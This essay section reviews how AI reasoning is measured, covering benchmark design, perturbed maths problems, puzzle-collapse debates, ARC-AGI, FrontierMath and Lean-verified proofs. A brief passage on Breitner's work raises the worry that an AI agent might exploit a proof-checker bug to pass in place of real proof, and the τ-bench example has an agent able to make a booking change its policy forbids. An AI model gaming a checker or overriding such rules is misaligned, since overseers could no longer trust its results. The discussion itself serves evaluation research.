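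They propose having the model justify its choice and grading the justification as well. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" but explains that all three are forms of energy, so it evidently knows the answer and deserves some credit. However, a good explanation does not prove that the model used that reasoning, so this format tests the ability to explain at least as much as it reveals the model's reasoning process.

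The objection applies equally to any test that grades only a final answer. Balepur and colleagues point out that pupils often have to show their working in mathematics exams, but GSM8K scores usually don't count it. End-state checks on agents also leave out the route, though this is deliberate. Switching from multiple choice to free answers helps only by making lucky guesses less likely. To find out whether the model reasoned, researchers need evidence about the process, for example from changing the problem and seeing whether the answer changes correctly.

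### No environment that responds

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can handle refunds. A multiple-choice question could describe a customer's request and offer four database searches, one of which is the right first step. A model that picks it has recognised a good search. On the job, it would have to write the search itself, read the result, notice that two customers have the same name and find out which one is asking. If it refunded the wrong customer, it would have to notice and correct the mistake. A multiple-choice test includes none of these steps, because the next question is the same whatever the model answers.

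A multiple-choice question that describes a failed search and offers four ways to continue doesn't test whether a model would notice the failure or think of the remedy itself, because the question supplies both. Writing a follow-up question for every possible answer soon becomes impossible, since ten steps with four options each have 4^10, or just over a million, paths. A program could solve this problem by working out what happens after each choice, but such a program is an environment, and the test would then be a test of an agent.

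Multiple-choice tests can't show whether an agent recovers from a wrong turn because nothing in them responds to its choices. A test could offer a menu at every step, as a bank's telephone system does, and still measure recovery if each choice affected what came next. GSM8K takes free answers, but nothing in it responds to them, so neither repairing the options nor removing them solves the problem.

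A fixed test may be enough to support a claim about reasoning on self-contained problems, because a model can catch a mistake in its own calculation without interacting with an environment, and its score will improve when it does. Such a test can't support a claim about tool use or long tasks on its own, because many mistakes in that work show up only in the results of an action.

### What multiple choice is still good for

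Multiple-choice tests are much quicker to run than tests of agents. Vals AI measured about 58 seconds per GPQA Diamond question for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation by OpenAI, the same model took about 75 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. But multiple choice may have no advantage over free answers. When Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models, free answers graded by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

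Multiple-choice grading is also objective, since anyone with the answer key can repeat it and a model can't raise its score with persuasive wording. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only on answer matching.

Quick, automatic grading makes large samples practical. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for a score of 90% on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, and 1.4 points for a score of 96% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, so a large sample is a substantial advantage when models differ only slightly.

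The remaining defence of multiple-choice tests is that their scores correlate with other measures, so even an artificial test may identify the better model. Desai and colleagues found that models rank similarly on "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks, and a model that does badly on MMLU is unlikely to be the best choice for difficult work. However, the correlation is little help in choosing among the leading models. The table gives scores that OpenAI published for five of them on GPQA Diamond and two tests of agents. In AutomationBench, agents carry out tasks in simulated business software, and in Terminal-Bench they work on a computer through typed commands.

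| Model | GPQA Diamond | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 41.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 18.1% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.2% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 17.4% | 44.5% |

Someone choosing among the five models for work in business software would learn almost nothing from their GPQA Diamond scores. Those scores are within 3.4 points of each other, but the same models are 24 points apart on AutomationBench and more than 20 on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol is second on GPQA Diamond and last on Terminal-Bench. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation between the benchmarks, and the narrow range of GPQA scores would make one hard to see anyway.

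## Measuring reasoning by changing familiar problems

Researchers who test reasoning define it in different ways. Some define it as making valid inferences, where each step follows from the ones before. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to puzzles: a model reasons if each of its moves obeys the rules and the moves together reach the goal. Others define reasoning as solving problems that take several steps, which is roughly what Cobbe and colleagues meant when they built GSM8K. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, add novelty by defining logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, which excludes repeating a remembered solution.

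A student who recites a memorised proof gives a valid argument with many steps but does nothing new, so whether this counts as reasoning depends on the definition.

Psychologists usually treat reasoning as a broad ability made up of narrower ones. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, lists inductive tasks (such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), deductive tasks (such as syllogisms), and planning tasks that require a search through many steps. On this view, a set of word problems or a single puzzle tests only part of reasoning.

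### Recall as the rival explanation

Because of contamination, a model may get a problem right by remembering the answer. If it has seen many similar problems, it may also apply their usual solution without checking that the solution fits, which researchers often call "pattern matching".

To find out whether a model is doing more than recalling an answer, researchers change a problem that it can already solve. The change should make the remembered answer useless but leave the reasoning as hard as before. If scores stay the same, the model can't have been relying on memory of the original. If they fall, the model may have been relying on recall, but the new problem may also be harder, or the model may have misunderstood the change.

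### New problems of the same kind

The simplest change is to write new problems. Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k to measure contamination. They showed writers three GSM8K problems and asked for another that took a given number of steps to solve. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model must find the selling price per share. Each share must gain $4, so the answer is $44.

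A lower score on the new set could simply mean that the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues used people to compare the two sets. When 19 annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. The new problems therefore seem to be no harder.

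Some models still did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text (a rank correlation of 0.6), as you would expect if they had memorised some of it. But memorisation explains only a small part of most scores. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems and still solved over half of them.

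The strongest models of 2024 may have shown no gap because they had learned to solve problems like those in GSM8K, whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely than the other explanation, that developers removed GSM8K from the training data. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models.

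GSM1k can detect whether a model has memorized particular problems. It is less useful for detecting pattern matching, because Lee's shares are much like the shares in many other school problems.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, made 50 versions of each problem, and tested 25 models on them. A template for the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, would describe someone selling clips to x friends in April and half as many in May. Here x has to be even, and the answer is always 1.5x.

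Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Researchers dispute whether the drops are statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most were, using a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original problems are also a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the drops are not significant if the originals are treated that way. The objection seems right. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

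Two other changes had much larger effects. One was adding conditions. In the original version of one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The hardest version adds a lower rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18.

The other change was to add a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

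| Model | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning formally. The added conditions are weak evidence for this, because anyone would make more mistakes on a longer problem. The irrelevant details are better evidence, since ignoring the small kiwis takes no extra arithmetic. A model that subtracts them seems to be using every number in the problem out of habit.

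But schoolchildren learn the same habit, and some of the details are less clearly irrelevant than the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins". A careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated items. Still, confusion about the rules can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B did no better after seeing eight worked examples in which the solution ignored a detail of this kind.

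All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Even among them, o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, handled the added conditions, and its accuracy fell the least when problems included irrelevant details. So the results show a weakness of those models but are poor evidence that language models in general can't reason.

### Unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept familiar tasks but changed their rules, and called the new versions counterfactual tasks. One is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and whose second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 25 and 36, one first adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 62, where ordinary arithmetic would give 61.

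The best model of the time, GPT-4, got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues checked whether it had understood the instruction by asking it which number comes next in base 9 (20 follows 18, for example), and it was right 90% of the time. Misunderstanding the instruction therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

GPT-4 did better on sums in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74%) than in base 9. The number of digits doesn't explain why it did worse in base 9 than in base 8, because sums tend to have more digits in base 8. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and almost never use base 9, so the pattern suggests that familiarity matters more than difficulty.

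With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The examples did not contain the answers to the test, so the model must have been able to apply the procedure to new numbers, and the lower score understated its ability. Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap completely, because the improvement was levelling off.

Ten other tasks gave similar results. When asked whether a four-move chess opening was legal, GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing, even though it could say where the pieces started. The drop was smaller on logic problems, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

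Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that part of the skill transfers. Wu and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models were only reciting. They also acknowledge that people may do worse under unfamiliar rules when they have little time, but expect people to manage with enough time.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning with four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The prompt explains the rules, and a program checks every move. The test led to a much broader debate.

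The best known of the four is Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, and the first holds a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest at the top. The model has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the puzzle can be solved in seven moves: disk 1 to the third peg, disk 2 to the second, disk 1 to the second, disk 3 to the third, disk 1 to the first, disk 2 to the third, disk 1 to the third.

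To move the largest of n disks, one must first move the other n − 1 out of the way and afterwards move them back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning until about the point where they began to fail, and then wrote less, though most were still well under their token limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

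Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such models may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* called the paper "pretty devastating". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison was less impressed and compared the puzzles to the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

### The dispute over the collapse

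The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was largely written by Claude Opus. It argues that the test's design caused the failures. One objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted them as failures.

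Lawsen was right about this, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves those cases out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

Another objection is that the models ran out of room, or stopped because the answer was getting too long. Lawsen quotes a model that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves alone needs the following space:

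| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so a complete answer for 13 disks could not fit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But a complete answer for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens plus the reasoning, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short because they misjudged how many tokens they could use.

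That may explain some failures, but not illegal moves, which are worse than stopping early. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

Later experiments confirm that space was not the main problem at this size. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through Tower of Hanoi a few moves per response, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 reached their limit at seven or eight disks, even though no answer hit the 30,000-token cap.

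Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could express the method in general form, but it is weak evidence that they worked it out rather than recalled it. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, solutions are probably in the training data.

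### Length and difficulty

The models failed at eight disks for some reason other than space, possibly because the solution takes more moves than it does for five disks rather than because it requires harder reasoning. The same simple rule works for any number of disks: move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each added disk means more moves and so more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never.

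Real errors are less regular than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate would not predict. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation in which small inaccuracies build up as a model processes a long run of similar tokens, and the output is wrong once their total crosses a threshold. In the case where errors can build up in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy reduces to

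a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. This looks like a collapse, but the model is doing the same thing at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. So accumulated error is a plausible cause of the failures in Tower of Hanoi, though other causes may contribute.

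It would also explain why supplying the method made no difference. Being given the method should have helped models that couldn't find it, but not models that already knew it and made mistakes carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues take the result as evidence of a limit in following logical steps, which is compatible with the same explanation. One condition in *LEAD* (2026), a later study of long reasoning, would help to separate the two. It supplies the best strategy and asks for one move at a time, with only the current position in the prompt.

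Whether such slips count as failures of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. A model that makes an illegal move at step 40 has failed if reasoning means producing valid steps. But if reasoning means working out something new, Tower of Hanoi is a poor test because the method is well known.

River Crossing is better evidence of a limit in the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, since those models failed at a puzzle with an 11-move solution. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried only solvable cases, a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, so the length of the solution clearly wasn't what made a puzzle hard. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

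Newer models still fail when puzzles get large enough. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that accuracy would fall gradually if a model really reasoned, rather than suddenly as it would if the model relied on pattern matching.

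This argument doesn't work. Utsho and colleagues themselves point out that a constant chance of error at each step would produce a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the number of steps. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and any falling curve has such a point. A sudden drop therefore can't show which kind of model it is. Comparing puzzles that need equally long answers but different amounts of search would give better evidence.

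### Written reasoning as evidence

The same wrong answer can have several causes, and grading the written reasoning instead of the answer sometimes makes the cause clear. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini wrote that it needed to subtract the five smaller kiwis, so there is little doubt about where it went wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues did this systematically for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They extracted every solution in its reasoning and checked each one with the puzzle program. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found a correct solution late, and on the hardest it never found one. The final answers alone would not have shown this. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, so Shojaee and colleagues couldn't include those models in this part of the study.

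Visible reasoning is also an incomplete record, because a model can do a good deal of computation without writing it down. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 got every two-digit sum in base 10 right without being asked to work step by step. Asking it to do so lowered its accuracy in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%, but helped in base 9. Someone who graded only the written steps in base 8 would have underestimated the model. Lawsen similarly notes that in large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, models tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list of moves.

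Even the steps a model writes may not be the ones it used, and Shojaee and colleagues cite research in which the reasoning and the final answer disagreed. Written steps are more likely to matter when a problem is too long to solve without them. On medium-sized puzzles, models that reasoned at length did much better than versions of the same models that did not, so writing the steps evidently helped. But this shows only that the text as a whole was useful, and any particular sentence in it may have played no part.

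Researchers can test a model's written reasoning as a hypothesis by changing the problem. If o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis because it treats every number as part of the calculation, it should also subtract five kiwis that were "a bit greener than average". It should get the total right when the sentence has "some" instead of "five".

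## Measuring reasoning on problems that are new

A changed version of a familiar problem may still resemble something in a model's training data. Researchers can instead use problems whose solutions a model can't have learned, because those solutions are unpublished or still unknown.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known argument for testing this way. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in ten games and the other in a thousand. A test of skill gives them the same score, though the first learned far more efficiently. Developers can raise a system's skill by training it more, so Chollet argues that a test has to control for the system's prior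 knowledge and practice.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for measuring reasoning, because if a system solves an unfamiliar kind of problem with little practice, recall is a poor explanation, whether or not we call the result intelligence.

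### Grids with a hidden rule

Chollet's paper introduced a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines on a black background, and the second grids the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. The test-taker has to notice that an outline with a gap stays empty. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, not language or school knowledge.

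Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 arrived.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A task may require several steps, or symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. People take an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all of them were solvable. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24%, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that competitors had limited computing resources,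 so their scores don't show what larger systems could do.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the single puzzle with a series of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to find out by experiment what the keys do, guess what ends a level and then plan how to get there. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

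The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, the level score is

S = (h/a)²

with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Reasoning between moves is free under this formula, although it costs money. Testing one leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A model that finishes a level just within that limit gets only about 4% for it.

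Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who got stuck.

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10% on the games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. A model would get about 0.5% by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games and completing nothing else, so these scores are not success rates. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are a starting point and don't indicate what AI could do by the end of 2026.

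### Practice and presentation

The foundation believes that practice on similar tasks has raised scores on the first two versions of ARC. A developer can have a model write new tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the secret test tasks are new only in their details. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which it gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as arrays of numbers, without naming the test or the colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are ARC's colours for those numbers.

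Gemini 3's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material. Finding out how much this affected its score would require comparing models trained with and without such tasks.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also tests models without tools or a special scaffold, so that it measures the model and not the scaffold builder's ingenuity. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a scaffold from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the scaffold. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho lets a model build a working simulation of each game and test it against what has happened so far. But a program that replays human moves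 also gets 100% on those games, so Tycho's score is weak evidence of how it would do on games its designers had never seen.

Another objection is that people see a picture while a model may receive thousands of numbers. The foundation replies that the format can't have been the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 nearly solved one game through the same interface once it had the right scaffold. This is convincing for that game, but a better presentation might still help with others, and a scaffold may itself change how a model processes the grid. A better test would be to give one model the same secret games in several formats.

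### Secret problems with checkable answers

Research mathematics is the other main source of new problems. Mathematicians wrote the original FrontierMath problems for the benchmark, and most have a final answer that a program can check. Because the problems are unpublished, models are allowed to search the web while they work. The hardest group, Tier 4, has 50 problems, two of them public. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the other 48 in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two.

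OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of those 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. If a model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, that would be a warning sign, but with six or eight successes in total, even a large difference could be due to chance.

As on GSM8K, a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. Suppose we put some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line. With two, three and four points, the lines cut the disc into at most 2, 4 and 8 regions. Someone who guesses that the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points, but the rule fails at six points, where the maximum is 31 rather than 32. If a test asked only about five points, that person would get full marks despite using a false rule.

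### Grading the proof

Asking for a proof solves this, but somebody has to check the proof. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems and got 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Expert grading is practical for six problems a year, but few people are qualified to grade research-level proofs, and they can miss a gap in a long argument.

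Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Persuasive wording does not affect the result, and the length of the proof hardly matters.

The kernel can't check whether a statement matches its intended meaning. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove the statement by showing that 2 is not such a sum, and Lean would rightly accept the disproof.

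The kernel may also contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. Still, he built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof.

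### Unsolved problems as test items

If a computer can check solutions to a problem, the test's designers don't need to know one. This lets them use unsolved problems, which have the great advantage of having no answer key to leak. Even a model trained on everything written about the subject has to contribute something new to solve one.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* applies this idea to 50 problems, as of its expansion in July 2026. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can easily check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Mathematicians had been unable to find one until August 2026, when an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

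Such problems are hard to choose well. Epoch AI removed two because the checking programs might miss correct solutions, and another because the counterexample needed to solve it may be too large for the program to check. It also removed the first problem that AI solved, a conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, but Epoch AI later decided that the problem wasn't notable enough. A problem may well look less notable after a machine has solved it, so judgements of notability are more trustworthy when made beforehand.

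Deciding who solved a problem is also difficult. When people and AI together settled a question about the mathematical object M23, one of the people said the boundary between their contributions was unclear. Epoch AI recorded a human solution, because at the time it counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. In September 2026 it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. The number of problems counted as solved by AI can therefore rise even if no more problems have been solved.

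An open problem works as a test of this kind only once. After someone publishes a solution, the next model may have read it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem that AI has helped to solve is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to grade by reading.

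The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The theorem's statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, including con-leche, accepted every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he also successfully checked the proof, as well as a 76,000-line version that Anthropic staff and Claude posted five days later.

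Proof checkers can verify the argument, but people do not yet understand it nearly as well. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. But a test of ability only requires the proof to be correct, and Claude can't have recalled it because no earlier proof existed.

Claude did have help, however. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the analogous situation for the real problem. After that, Claude increasingly took over. For example, the proof links many copies of one construction in a chain, and Claude suggested the length of the chain. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near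 the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

Alpöge seems to have supplied the early direction and some of the founding ideas, and Claude to have contributed much of the technical argument that followed. Nobody can put a percentage on each one's share, and the account comes from one of the participants, who works for Claude's developer.

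Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have solved it alone. He gets some support from an earlier attempt, reported by Anthropic in August 2026, in which Claude worked on the hypothesis with almost no guidance. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet the work, while the staff did little more than encourage it. The attempt did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new partial result, which Anthropic describes as a by-product. The two attempts may have differed in more than guidance, so a fair comparison would give the same model the same time and computing power without Alpöge's ideas. For now, the proof is evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guide.

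### From a success to a success rate

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like these an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. One verified success is enough to support that claim, however many other attempts fail. But a list of successes can't be used to estimate how often AI would succeed on other problems.

Reasoning on new problems is hard to measure partly because people choose the problems, or announce only their successes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Its models' success rate would be 71% if they had tried 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if they had tried 100,000.

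The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this suspicion. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named it for decades as the result to watch for, so nobody picked it afterwards for being easy for AI. Forecasters didn't expect it to be easy either. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of prize problems that includes the hypothesis. Naming a problem in advance prevents people from selecting it after the fact, but it doesn't reveal how many attempts failed or what they cost.

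Failed attempts are harder to find. Epoch AI runs models four times on each of its open problems, with up to a million tokens of output per run, but in June 2026 it stopped displaying failures on its website. OpenAI has also bought access to the checking programs, which don't contain solutions but let a company try as often as it likes and know when it has succeeded.

To measure a success rate, researchers must fix the list of problems and the budget in advance and count every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom do this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. The models work alone, with at most $300 to spend per problem, and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. With so few successes, the rate for similar problems could plausibly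 be from under 1% to about 10%. A larger budget or an expert guide might raise it.

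## Measuring tool use

A tool is a program that a model can use by writing a request, known as a call, in a fixed format. The call names the tool and supplies its arguments, the inputs it needs. The scaffold then runs the program and shows the model the result. Some tools only look things up, like a search engine, while others change things, like an airline's booking system.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes an imaginary airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but its booking software does not enforce the rule. If a customer with a basic economy ticket for Tuesday asks the airline's agent to move her to a Wednesday flight, the agent is able to make the change and has to know that it shouldn't.

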